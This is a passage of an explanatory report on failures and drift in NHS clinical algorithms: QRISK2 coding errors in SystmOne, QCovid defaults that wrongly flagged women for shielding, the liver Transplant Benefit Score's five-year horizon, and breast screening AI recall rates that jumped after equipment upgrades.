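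If a code is missing from the translation, the software treats the patient as not having the condition. If a code is linked to the wrong input, the patient can gain a risk factor they do not have. NHS England's letter to practices, reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, said scores could be wrong when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the medical record or searched its records for patients at risk. Scores were unaffected if the GP cleared the form and entered everything by hand. A GP who knew the patient well might have noticed a missing diagnosis on the form, but having to check every entry would defeat the purpose of filling it in automatically.

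### How one wrong code changes the score

The effect of a single condition on a score can be worked out roughly as follows:

risk with the condition = 1 − (1 − risk without it)^h

Here h is the hazard ratio, the factor by which the condition multiplies the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, fitted a model similar to QRISK. In women, their model gives an h of about 1.32 for rheumatoid arthritis and 1.92 for type 2 diabetes. The table applies these figures to three invented women.

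| Patient | Error in the data | Correct score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who has rheumatoid arthritis | Arthritis missing | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Beth, who has rheumatoid arthritis | Arthritis missing | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Carol, who does not have diabetes | Diabetes added | 6.0% | 11.2% |

Anna should be offered a statin but is not, while Carol is offered one based on a disease she does not have. Beth's score is also wrong, but her treatment stays the same. A missing arthritis code changes the statin decision only for women whose score without the code is between about 7.7% and 10%, which helps explain how a fault can affect many more scores than treatments. Before 2014, the missing code would not have changed Anna's treatment either, because both of her scores were well below the 20% threshold then in use.

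In the same model, starting a statin would cut Anna's ten-year risk from 10.4% to about 7.6%. If 100 women like her went untreated for ten years, about three would have a heart attack or stroke that a statin could have prevented.

### Seven years of errors and a slow response

TPP said some of the faults dated from 2009. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that GPs learned the size of the problem on 29 April 2016, but GP leaders said pop-up messages had been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months. TPP did not disable the calculator until May, when the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, told it to. The MHRA also planned to examine why the tool had stayed in use for so long.

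By 9 June TPP had corrected the code translation, and it said the calculator had passed external validation. A similar test at the start could have found the errors. TPP could have invented a patient for each relevant diagnosis code, run them through SystmOne, and compared the results with the scores from entering the same details into QRISK2 by hand.

TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Pulse reported that the figure was closer to 300,000 by 2017. Some risk scores were too high and others too low, and MHRA (2016) described the overall risk to the affected patients as low. TPP said most of the changes in score were too small to alter treatment.

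NHS England asked practices to start with people not taking statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. Next came people not taking statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, and then people on statins whose new score was below 10%. The last group was people with untreated high blood pressure whose score had risen to 20% or more. Three of the four groups were people who might need more treatment. This reflects the greater danger of missing a high-risk patient and is not evidence that most of the errors made scores too low.

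The review could not count the software's mistakes exactly, because the new scores used current data. A patient first scored in 2010 was six years older by 2016 and could have crossed the threshold for that reason alone. Statins also lower cholesterol, so a low new score for someone taking them did not prove that the original score had been too high. NHS England suggested that these patients could continue taking statins or try stopping, and be rescored every year if they stopped.

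The review was also not designed to find people who had already come to harm. If the software had scored a man at 8% instead of 11% in 2015, and he had then had a heart attack and started taking statins, he would not have been in any of the four groups. Someone who had died would not have been in them either.

NHS England warned in 2016 that about half of practices had not yet opened their lists of patients for review, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. The Department of Health stopped NHS organisations from negotiating new contracts with TPP. From February 2017 practices could claim £6.50 for each patient reviewed. TPP funded these payments, at a possible total cost of £1.95 million.

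The payment scheme could have supplied some of the missing evidence. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) required each participating practice to declare how many patients it had reviewed and how many needed a consultation to update their treatment. NHS England does not appear to have published the national totals. They would have shown how many people needed a change of treatment, but not how many had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or side effects from a drug they did not need.

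### QCovid and the shielding list

Shielding meant staying at home as much as possible to avoid catching Covid. The NHS at first advised people to shield based on single risk factors, such as a particular disease. QCovid, a model from the University of Oxford, estimated someone's risk of catching Covid and dying of it from many factors combined, including age, ethnicity, weight, deprivation and health conditions.

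In February 2021 NHS Digital, which then ran the NHS's national data systems, applied QCovid to records from seven national datasets. Its *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* gives two thresholds for high risk: a 0.5% risk of catching Covid and dying, or a risk ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. The second threshold matters most for young people. If a healthy woman of 32 had a risk of 1 in 50,000, another woman of her age would count as high risk at 1 in 5,000, which is only 0.02%.

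Many records were incomplete, so NHS Digital filled the gaps with default values.

| Missing information | Default |
|---|---|
| Body mass index (BMI) | 31 |
| Ethnicity | The ethnic group with the highest risk |
| Sex | The sex with the higher risk |
| Postcode | Average UK deprivation |

The default BMI of 31 counts as obese. NHS Digital described it as the midpoint of its data, but the adults in Pate and colleagues' study had an average BMI of about 26. NHS Digital may have had more data on people with health problems, because doctors weigh them more often. In that case, the default would have been too high for a healthy young woman who had never needed weighing.

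### Why women with past gestational diabetes were flagged

Gestational diabetes develops during pregnancy and can go away after the birth. Digital Health's *NHS Digital reviewing algorithm after women incorrectly told to shield* (2021) reported that NHS Digital had acknowledged its data listed some women as having diabetes when they had only had gestational diabetes. Missing data could then raise the same women's risk scores further.

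Suppose, using invented figures, that a diabetes code multiplies a young woman's risk by 4, the default ethnicity by 2 and the default BMI by 1.3. Her relative risk comes to 10.4, which is over the threshold, so she goes on the list. It would have been 4 with her real weight and ethnicity, or 2.6 with the defaults but no diabetes code. Neither error alone would have put her on the list, so testing each one separately might have found nothing wrong.

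NHS Digital argued that the model was right to include many of these women, because past gestational diabetes makes type 2 diabetes more likely and some women have type 2 without knowing it. That is a good reason to offer a blood test, but a weaker one for treating all women with that history as if they already had diabetes.

Pulse reported that NHS England wrote to about 1.7 million people and asked GPs to prioritise 820,000 of them for vaccination. It also reported NHS Digital figures for 22 February, which show just over 1.5 million additions to the list. Of these, 787,000 were women and 275,000 were under 40. NHS Digital does not appear to have published how many people were added wrongly because of gestational diabetes.

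The correction depended on women asking to be removed. A GP could remove a woman if she had no other significant condition, her BMI was between 16 and 41, and a blood sugar test taken since the birth and within the past 12 months did not show diabetes. A woman without a recent test would presumably have had to go out for one. Women who were removed would still be called early for a vaccine.

Like the exam grades model, this version of QCovid was used for a single national exercise, so drift had no time to develop. NHS Digital left people with Down's syndrome out of the exercise partly because it already knew of a fault in how records coded the condition. A clinician's check of a few hundred flagged women under 40 would probably have revealed the gestational diabetes problem before any letters went out.

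### Whether it was safer to include too many people

The Department of Health and Social Care followed clinical advice in choosing the cautious defaults. A person wrongly left off the list could catch Covid and die, whereas a person wrongly included would get an early vaccine and advice they were free to ignore. NHS Digital also put people on the list before their GPs had reviewed them, to save time during a winter when delay could lead to deaths.

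This is a strong argument for people near the 0.5% threshold. If 200 of them were left off the list, one would be expected to die of Covid. The argument is much weaker for the young women in the example above, whose risk was 1 in 5,000, because 5,000 of them would have to be left off for one expected death. If all 5,000 were put on the list instead, the letter would frighten many of them, and some would stop going to work or seeing their families. Vaccine was also scarce, so moving one person up the queue meant somebody else waited longer.

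The NHS could have treated vaccination and shielding separately. Offering an early vaccine to everyone the model flagged would have done little harm beyond delaying other people's vaccines. The NHS could have waited a few days before sending shielding advice to people whose score relied on default values. NHS Digital could identify these people because it marked their GP records.

### How heart-risk formulas lose calibration

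Even a correctly installed formula can become inaccurate. Heart disease and strokes became much less common in England between 1998 and 2015, so people with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol had a lower risk than before. This change, called concept drift, makes an old formula overestimate risk.

Pate and colleagues measured the effect in the records of 3.9 million patients. They fitted a model to data from before 2010 and tested it on people who joined the study later. Its predictions for these people were much too high. Allowing for the downward trend reduced the average predicted five-year risk from 1.28% to 0.83% in women and from 1.91% to 1.27% in men, and brought the predictions much closer to what happened.

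Correcting for such a trend could be dangerous if statins had caused it. Patients would appear to be at low risk because doctors had given statins to similar patients, and doctors might then not offer them statins. Pate and colleagues therefore estimated what the risks would have been if nobody had started taking statins, and still found a reduction of about a third. They did not rule out other drugs or changes in how doctors recorded disease as causes, and they wanted other researchers to repeat the work before anyone changed the scores that GPs use.

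Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, calculated that 62% of women and 51% of men with a risk of 10% or more would fall below that threshold if the trend were allowed for. In England that would be almost 4 million people.

QRISK's developers have regularly refitted the formula to newer data, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. They built QRISK3, the current version, on data from 1998 to 2015 without distinguishing earlier years from later ones, so its predictions partly reflect the higher disease rates of the early years.

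*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) describes QR4, a possible successor to QRISK3 developed from the records of 10 million adults between 2010 and 2021. It reports that QRISK3 overestimated risk among higher-risk people in England. In a test group of 3.2 million, replacing QRISK3 with QR4 moved 81,146 people below the 10% threshold and 3,554 above it, or 2.6% of the group. Only 0.5% changed category when QR4 was compared with a model that used QRISK3's risk factors but the newer data. Most of the difference between QRISK3 and QR4 therefore seems to come from the newer data rather than QR4's additional risk factors.

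The evidence on QRISK3 is mixed, however. In the same paper, its calibration slope for women in England was 1.00, compared with 0.87 for QR4. The slope should be 1 if predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious.

### Current guidance and the move to QRISK3

NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84, and accepts QRISK2 only where GP systems do not yet have QRISK3. QRISK2 may underestimate risk for people with conditions it leaves out, such as migraine or severe mental illness. NICE warns that risk tools can also underestimate risk for some other groups, including people treated for HIV. A formula that overestimates risk on average can therefore still underestimate it for particular patients.

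NICE has also made the 10% threshold less rigid. Its *Review decision* (2025) quotes guidance that doctors should not rule out a statin just because someone's score is low. A patient like Anna, with a false score of 8%, would now be more likely to be offered one.

The switch to QRISK3 has been slow. It needs seven more pieces of information than QRISK2, and according to NHS Health Check guidance, staff do not routinely collect any of them at the checks offered to people aged 40 to 74. Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* reports that EMIS, another GP record system, lost its QRISK2 calculator while GPs were still waiting for QRISK3. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, saw this as a risk to patients. One software supplier decided against building a QRISK3 calculator into EMIS and SystmOne, and Ardens' *QRISK3 calculator*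 cites the 2016 errors as an example of the risks.

When SystmOne's calculator failed in 2016, TPP directed GPs to the online version. In October 2025, NICE removed its reference to the online QRISK3 because health professionals should not use it for direct patient care, according to NICE's *Update information*. GPs therefore now depend more on the calculators in their own record systems, such as the one that failed in 2016.

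## Liver allocation: a score with disputed effects on younger patients

Since March 2018, a national score has determined which UK adult gets the first offer of many donated livers. The Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much longer each person on the waiting list would live with the liver than without it, but it counts only the next five years. In modelling, older patients scored almost twice as high as equally ill younger ones. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, although other changes may have contributed.

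The score uses conventional regression, not machine learning. Its designers chose the five-year limit before launch, so the limit did not result from model drift. A design defect kept livers from many cancer patients. The survival data behind the score had also become outdated, but no published analysis appears to show that this harmed younger patients.

### Who gets the offer

NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation, reported that 781 people were waiting for a liver in March 2025. Until 2018, it offered most livers to the transplant centre responsible for the donor's hospital, and the centre's doctors chose the patient, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. That system measured urgency with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a formula based on a few blood tests.

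The new scheme covers livers from donors who die of a brain injury, and offers them to named patients anywhere in the UK. Children and people whose liver has suddenly failed are among those with separate priority. Software randomly assigns each remaining liver to one of two groups. About 90% go to people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, and the score ranks the patients in this group. The other 10% go to people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, in order of waiting time.

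The scheme does not cover livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. They go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors decide who gets them. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

### How the score works

The score is the difference between two predictions:

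score = expected days alive with the transplant − expected days alive without it

Both predictions count only the next five years, or 1,826 days. If S(t) is the chance of being alive after t days, each one is the area under the survival curve:

expected days alive = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ S(t) dt

The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains the score more simply as the difference in someone's chances of being alive in five years. That is not exactly what the score measures. Without a transplant, a person who would die next month would get a much higher score than one who would die in four years, even though neither would be alive in five years.

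The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 paper for its liver advisers, lists them. The patient's details include age, sex, type of disease, blood test results and, for cancer patients, the size and number of tumours. The donor's details include age, diabetes and cause of death. The calculation uses separate equations for people with and without cancer.

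Suppose Joan and Ben are both waiting for the same liver. All the figures are invented.

| | Joan, 64 | Ben, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive in the next five years, with the transplant | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Expected days alive in the next five years, without it | 300 | 900 |
| Score | 1,300 | 700 |
| Expected years of life, with the transplant | 14 | 35 |
| Expected years of life, without it | 1 | 3 |
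| Years gained over a lifetime | 13 | 32 |

Joan gets the offer, although Ben would gain 19 more years than she would. Most people survive the first five years after a transplant, so the first row differs little between patients. The score therefore depends mainly on how soon someone would die without a transplant.

A ten-year limit might still leave Joan ahead of Ben. Suppose that during years six to ten after a transplant, an average of 75% of patients like Joan and 83% of patients like Ben were alive. Without a transplant, none of the patients like Joan would be alive during those years, but 10% of those like Ben would. Joan's score would rise by about 1,370 days and Ben's by 1,330, so she would stay well ahead. Ben would overtake her only if the score counted the later years in which he would probably be alive and she would not.

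### Whether the score favours older people

Researchers tested the effect of age using the records of 1,808 people whom Edinburgh's transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. They combined the records with synthetic data and modelled each person's score. Patients aged 60 and over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups, but the predictions for the two groups differed greatly.

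| Median prediction | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Days alive without one | 263 | 861 |
| Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Almost the whole gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. This is consistent with the 2020 paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, which found that age was a statistically significant predictor of survival on the waiting list but not of survival after a transplant.

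The modelling shows that the score favours older patients, but not that its predictions are wrong, because older people may well die sooner than equally ill younger people. The researchers note that after the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and death rates on the waiting list evened out across age groups, which suggests that older patients had previously been at greater risk. They also warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. Records cannot show how long people who got a transplant would have lived without one.

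Younger people's waits have grown compared with older people's. BBC News reported in August 2023 that before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that the gap had since widened to 156 days. The headline's "four times longer" seems to describe the growth of this gap, not the ratio between the two groups' waits.

The score may not be the only reason for the wider gap. The British Liver Trust (2023) pointed out that the number of adults waiting had risen by 50% since 2019/20. A longer queue would lengthen waits most for people with low scores, who were often younger.

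Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had been waiting two years for a liver when BBC News interviewed her. She had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital and was in pain every day. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, recounts a Financial Times investigation that also covered her case that November. A Birmingham liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

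That claim was too strong. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 had received them by other routes. At the scheme's average rate, 133 would be about 13% of the livers allocated in score order. People of that age were probably less than a fifth of the candidates for these livers, since only about a quarter of people joining the list with chronic liver disease were 44 or younger, and most cancer patients were older. On these rough figures, younger people may have received somewhat less than a proportionate share of livers, but the score did not exclude them.

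### Five years as a value judgement

The designers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not, according to a passage that Narayanan and colleagues quote. The limit was a practical compromise, but it acts as a value judgement because only years of life within the next five count. Amigo Loans made a similar substitution when it tested mainly whether it would get its money back, rather than whether borrowers could afford the loan.

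In 2015, before the launch, a patient group warned the scheme's planners that the limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients" and ignored the effect of long waits on their careers and families.

Counting whole lifetimes would create a different problem, because Ben would outrank Joan even though she would probably die within a year and he could probably wait for another liver. The score compares having this transplant with never having one, but Ben may be able to have one later. If Joan gets this liver and Ben gets one next year, both can live. This is a good argument for putting urgent patients first, provided Ben gets a liver before he is too ill for surgery. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told BBC News that younger patients deteriorate while they wait and that some die without a successful transplant.

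According to the British Liver Trust, the NHS considered designing the scheme to give livers to the sickest people, to those who would live longest afterwards, or to those who would gain the most extra life. It chose the third aim, but the five-year limit brings the score much closer to the first. Olive McGowan, NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse for donation and transplantation, defended the score on that basis, saying the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list. That is a reasonable priority, but NHS Blood and Transplant also expected the scheme to increase the years of life gained from donated livers. A five-year measure cannot show whether it has done so over patients' lifetimes.

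Heaton and Trivedi also argued that younger patients are often born with liver disease or develop it early, whereas drinking causes more of the disease in older people. This is an argument about who deserves a liver, and better survival predictions would not settle it. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group would disadvantage another. With too few livers, this is unavoidable, but the existing ranking also favours some patients over others.

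### Deaths on the waiting list

NHS Blood and Transplant monitors adults, except super-urgent patients, from the date they join the list. Its figures for people who died or became too ill include some who moved to the super-urgent list.

| Year of joining | Transplant within one year | Died or became too ill within one year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
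| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | not given |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first six months) |

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that waiting-list mortality was lower in the scheme's first two years than in the three years before it, and that survival after transplants did not get worse. But the scheme introduced the score and national offering at the same time, and there was no comparison group. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that national offering may have helped by giving very ill patients access to livers from outside their region.

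Covid disrupted transplants in 2020/21. Afterwards, the one-year figure stayed below its earlier level even though fewer people got a transplant within a year, which is encouraging for the scheme, but the two-year figures were close to the old ones. About a quarter of patients were still waiting after a year, compared with 14% to 19% before the scheme, so some deaths may have been delayed rather than prevented.

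Deaths are also a poor measure of the harm to a younger person who survives a long wait. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, includes accounts from people who lost their jobs or could barely walk while waiting. One person, who had a transplant at 27, had made plans to end their life. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood.

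### Why cancer patients received few offers

In a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) criticised the score's treatment of liver cancer. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the critics showed that adding cancer to a patient's details made the score predict longer survival without a transplant. In its first three years, excluding the Covid suspension, the score rarely allocated livers to people with cancer.

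The likely cause was the use of separate equations for patients with and without cancer. Cancer patients may join the list while their livers still work fairly well, so an equation based only on their records can predict long survival. This prediction does not mean cancer would help someone whose liver was already failing. The cancer data were also limited to 660 registrations, compared with 3,859 for people without cancer.

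This fault was hard to see in either set of equations alone, but the designers could easily have found it by comparing the two. They could have scored the same invented patient twice, once with cancer and once without, and checked whether the difference made sense.

The cancer fault cannot explain the disadvantage to younger people. The median age of people joining the list was 61 for those with cancer and 54 for those with chronic liver disease, so the fault mostly affected older patients. Correcting it could lengthen younger people's waits by giving cancer patients a larger share of the livers.

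NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring committee had noticed the low number of offers before the critics published their letter. In November 2019 the service's liver advisers agreed to review cancer patients' access to transplants, but the scheme did not get new equations until October 2022.

### Whether outdated data caused drift

The first version of the score used data from 2006 to 2012 for people without cancer and from 2009 to 2012 for people with it, so the newest records were more than five years old at the launch. By 2020 NHS Blood and Transplant had found that survival on the waiting list had improved for most types of liver disease. The old equations would underestimate how long people could live without a transplant, a loss of calibration like the one in the NHS heart-risk formulas. Some of this concept drift had probably happened before the score was first used.

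Drift's effect on the ranking is less clear, because a model can lose calibration and still rank people correctly. Drift would put younger people at a disadvantage only if their prospects without a transplant had improved less than older people's, or had got worse. The general improvement in survival does not show that either happened.

When statisticians refitted the equations to newer records, from 2010 to 2016, their working group accepted the new cancer scores but thought the scores for other patients conflicted with clinical opinion. The statisticians suspected that the fall in waiting-list deaths was partly responsible. Prompt transplants can make severe liver disease look less dangerous in the records, much as statins can hide heart risk. They therefore began testing a longer run of data, which went back to 2006 for people without cancer.

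### Who could question an offer

Most patients who received named offers had only one or two, although one had 34. A hospital could turn down a liver that did not suit the named patient, but its doctors could not move another patient up the ranking. The Financial Times found that doctors could not override a score and that patients could not appeal against one. Doctors had more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which PSC Support called a lifeline for some of its members.

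In 2018, PSC Support told people on the waiting list that they would soon receive a letter about the new scheme. Sarah Meredith joined the list three years later and learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and the NHS repeatedly told her that she would not understand an explanation. She eventually found an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison, a critic of the score, had built with his team. She could use it to see how her age affected the result without understanding the equations.

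### Revisions up to late 2026

The October 2022 update replaced the survival estimates for people with and without cancer, but kept the five-year limit. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the update had improved cancer patients' access. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant removed the effect of being in hospital from the equations for people without cancer, although that factor was statistically significant.

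Separately, the service gave priority to some critically ill people with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden deterioration in someone who already has liver disease. Royal Free Hospital reports that many of these patients are in their thirties or forties, and that 70% used to die within 28 days. The priority helps some of the sickest younger patients without changing the score for everyone else.

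On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared in the ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later. This was a process change, and running some recent donors' details through the new software before launch would probably have revealed it.

A formal review in 2025 proposed replacing the score. PSC Support's *NLOS*, which responds to a draft from that September, describes plans for a simpler ranking based on need, which could include quality of life as well as the risk of death. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted factor. Patients would be able to appeal and to check their own priority with a calculator. The draft also reported that the service had failed to carry out some agreed changes for more than five years.

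Removing age would not necessarily make the ranking fairer. If older people die sooner than equally ill younger people, a score that ignores age will underestimate older people's need. The recommendation's wording would allow age to be used in an adjusted form. A measure of quality of life could help younger patients with severe symptoms, but the review acknowledged that there are few validated tools for measuring it in these patients.

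The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the liver specialist who co-wrote the 2023 letter criticising the score. NHS Blood and Transplant does not appear to have published a start date for the new ranking. PSC Support wants doctors to keep their discretion over livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new ranking has proved fair.

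## Breast screening AI: recall rates that jumped when equipment changed

When mammography machines in Aberdeen received a software upgrade, the share of women whom an unchanged AI system would have called back for more tests roughly tripled. In London, another AI system at first flagged two to three times as many women as the first human reader did, because its threshold had been set using images from 2016. These are the best-measured UK cases of model drift. The main cause was data shift, meaning that newer equipment and software produced different images.

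They were also near misses, because the Aberdeen researchers used past images and the London system ran silently beside human readers, so the AI's errors did not affect patients' care. In a later Aberdeen trial the AI did affect care, but only by prompting experts to look again at some images. The experts recalled 55 more women as a result, 11 of whom had cancer. Unlike the formulas behind the NHS's heart-risk and liver scores, these systems use deep learning, a form of machine learning that finds its own patterns in images.

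### How a score becomes a recall

The NHS invites women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. Two trained readers examine each woman's images, and the programme's guidance for England, *Breast screening* (2024), requires this double reading. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want to recall a woman.

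Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. From 2016 to 2019, the Aberdeen service recalled 5.0% of the women it screened and found cancer in 0.8%, or about one in six of those it recalled.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. It does not always mean that a reader made a mistake. By the time of the first study, Aberdeen's experts had reviewed 86 interval cancers, and in 68 of them they could see no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram, even though they knew about the diagnosis.

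Mia, the AI system in the Aberdeen studies, gives each woman's images a score between 0 and 1, and its preset threshold for recall was 0.11. At that threshold, for example, Mia would recall a woman who scored 0.20, but at a threshold of 0.27 it would not. If new image processing then raised her score to 0.35, Mia would recall her even at the higher threshold, although her breasts had not changed.

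### The Aberdeen study

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women. At the preset threshold, it would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test group. The researchers then gave the manufacturer a separate set of local images with known outcomes, and the manufacturer used them to calculate new thresholds, which cut the recall rate to 13.0%.

| | Women recalled per 50,000 screened | Share of screen-detected cancers flagged |
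|---|---|---|
| AI, preset threshold | 24,100 | 98% |
| AI, recalibrated | 6,500 | 91% |
| First human reader | 2,700 | 86% |
| Whole service | 2,500 | 100% |

The service scores 100% by definition, because the last column counts only cancers that the service found. After recalibration, Mia also flagged about a third of the interval cancers in the test group, all of which the service had missed.

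Recalibration led to about 16,000 fewer recalls, but Mia also flagged 21 fewer of the 303 cancers in the test group. That trade-off is reasonable if a human reader also examines every image, and harder to accept otherwise.

Mia had ranked women well throughout, but its threshold was wrong, a loss of calibration like the one in the heart-risk formulas. Its training data included images from an older Hologic model, but nobody had previously evaluated it on images from the machine used in Aberdeen, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The preset threshold was therefore wrong for Aberdeen from the first day, which makes this a design defect in the local set-up rather than drift.

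The software upgrade caused drift. When the researchers first tried a single new threshold for every machine, they noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped on four machines at different times. Technical data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade to that machine. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

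The machines were upgraded on different dates, and the AI's recall rate jumped each time, which is strong evidence that the upgrades were responsible. A change in the women attending is unlikely to have coincided with the upgrade of each machine. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in much the same range and their accuracy did not fall, so staff looking at the images would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

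The final recalibration used a threshold of 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for later ones. The later images included so few cancers that the researchers had to add another 35 from one machine. They doubted that many screening centres could gather enough data to recalibrate an AI system on their own, and suggested a national framework with representative images.

If Mia had been working as a second reader when the machines changed, arbitration would have prevented many of the unnecessary recalls. But at a recall rate of 30%, Mia would have flagged 15,000 of every 50,000 women. Arbitrators would have had to review most of those cases, which could have taken up a great deal of the experts' time, even though the system was meant to save it.

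### Google's system in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-stage test of a Google system. The first stage used past mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months to count cancers that appeared later as well as those found at the time.

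On this measure the AI flagged 54% of cancers and the first human reader flagged 44%. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers that screening missed or that were not yet visible. The AI recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the reader. Per 50,000 women, it would have flagged about 90 more cancers and recalled about 500 more women. It did best with women attending for the first time, recalling 7.1% of them while the reader recalled 11.8%.

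The system also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Not all of those flags would have led to an earlier diagnosis, because the system marked the correct breast in 88% of them and the correct spot in only 58%.

The second stage was a silent trial, in which an AI system processes images from current patients but nobody uses the results in their care. This exposes the system to the machines and software that hospitals use now. Google's system read the mammograms of 9,266 women at 12 sites run by two London services between November 2023 and February 2024.

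The researchers chose each service's threshold using its 2016 images. After about two weeks, they found that the AI was recalling far too many women, so they raised the thresholds.

| | First weeks: AI | First weeks: first reader | After reset: AI | After reset: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The reset cut the AI's recalls per 50,000 women from 5,650 to 3,350 at the first service and from 6,150 to 5,000 at the second. The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The AI only just met that target at the first service, and at the second its rate was still 5.3 points above the first reader's.

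Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to newer machines, a different mix of women, and human readers who had become less inclined to recall. The change in the readers widened the gap between their recall rate and the AI's, but it cannot have raised the AI's rate, because the AI did not use their decisions.

The AI's recall rate on the past images had already differed by machine. It recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from the Selenia Dimensions, the same model as in Aberdeen, and 6.3% of those whose images came from the older Hologic machine. Only 4,692 of the women had images from the Selenia Dimensions, so they barely affected the overall rate. A threshold based on that group alone might have been much closer to what the London services needed in 2023.

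### The risk in resetting a threshold

No one yet knew which of the London women would develop an interval cancer, so the researchers reset the thresholds based mainly on recall rates. This is quick, and it works if the new machines have raised everybody's scores by a similar amount, because the order of the scores is then unchanged and a higher threshold picks out the same women as before.

Raising the threshold is less safe if the scores of healthy women have risen and those of women with cancer have not. Suppose an AI system flags 90 of 100 cancers and 10% of healthy women. A software upgrade then makes ordinary tissue look more suspicious, and the system flags 30% of healthy women. The hospital could raise the threshold until that figure returned to 10% and the recall rate looked normal, but the system might then flag only 75 of the 100 cancers instead of 90.

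Google's system seems to have avoided this. In London, as in the past images, a breast with a screen-detected cancer scored higher than one without about 98% of the time. But the London trial included only 73 cancers and lasted about two months at each service. Kelly and colleagues think that a new threshold can correct moderate drift, but that a large change in the images may require retraining.

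### GEMINI, an AI that prompted a second look

Aberdeen's later trial, GEMINI, used a newer version of Mia in 2023. Two people read every woman's images as usual, without seeing the AI's result (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). If they decided against recall but Mia flagged the case, senior readers looked at the images again with the suspicious areas marked.

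Mia prompted this extra review for 1,345 of the 10,889 women in the trial. The senior readers dismissed 96% of the flags, most often because earlier mammograms showed that the area had not changed. They spent half a minute or less on most of the images.

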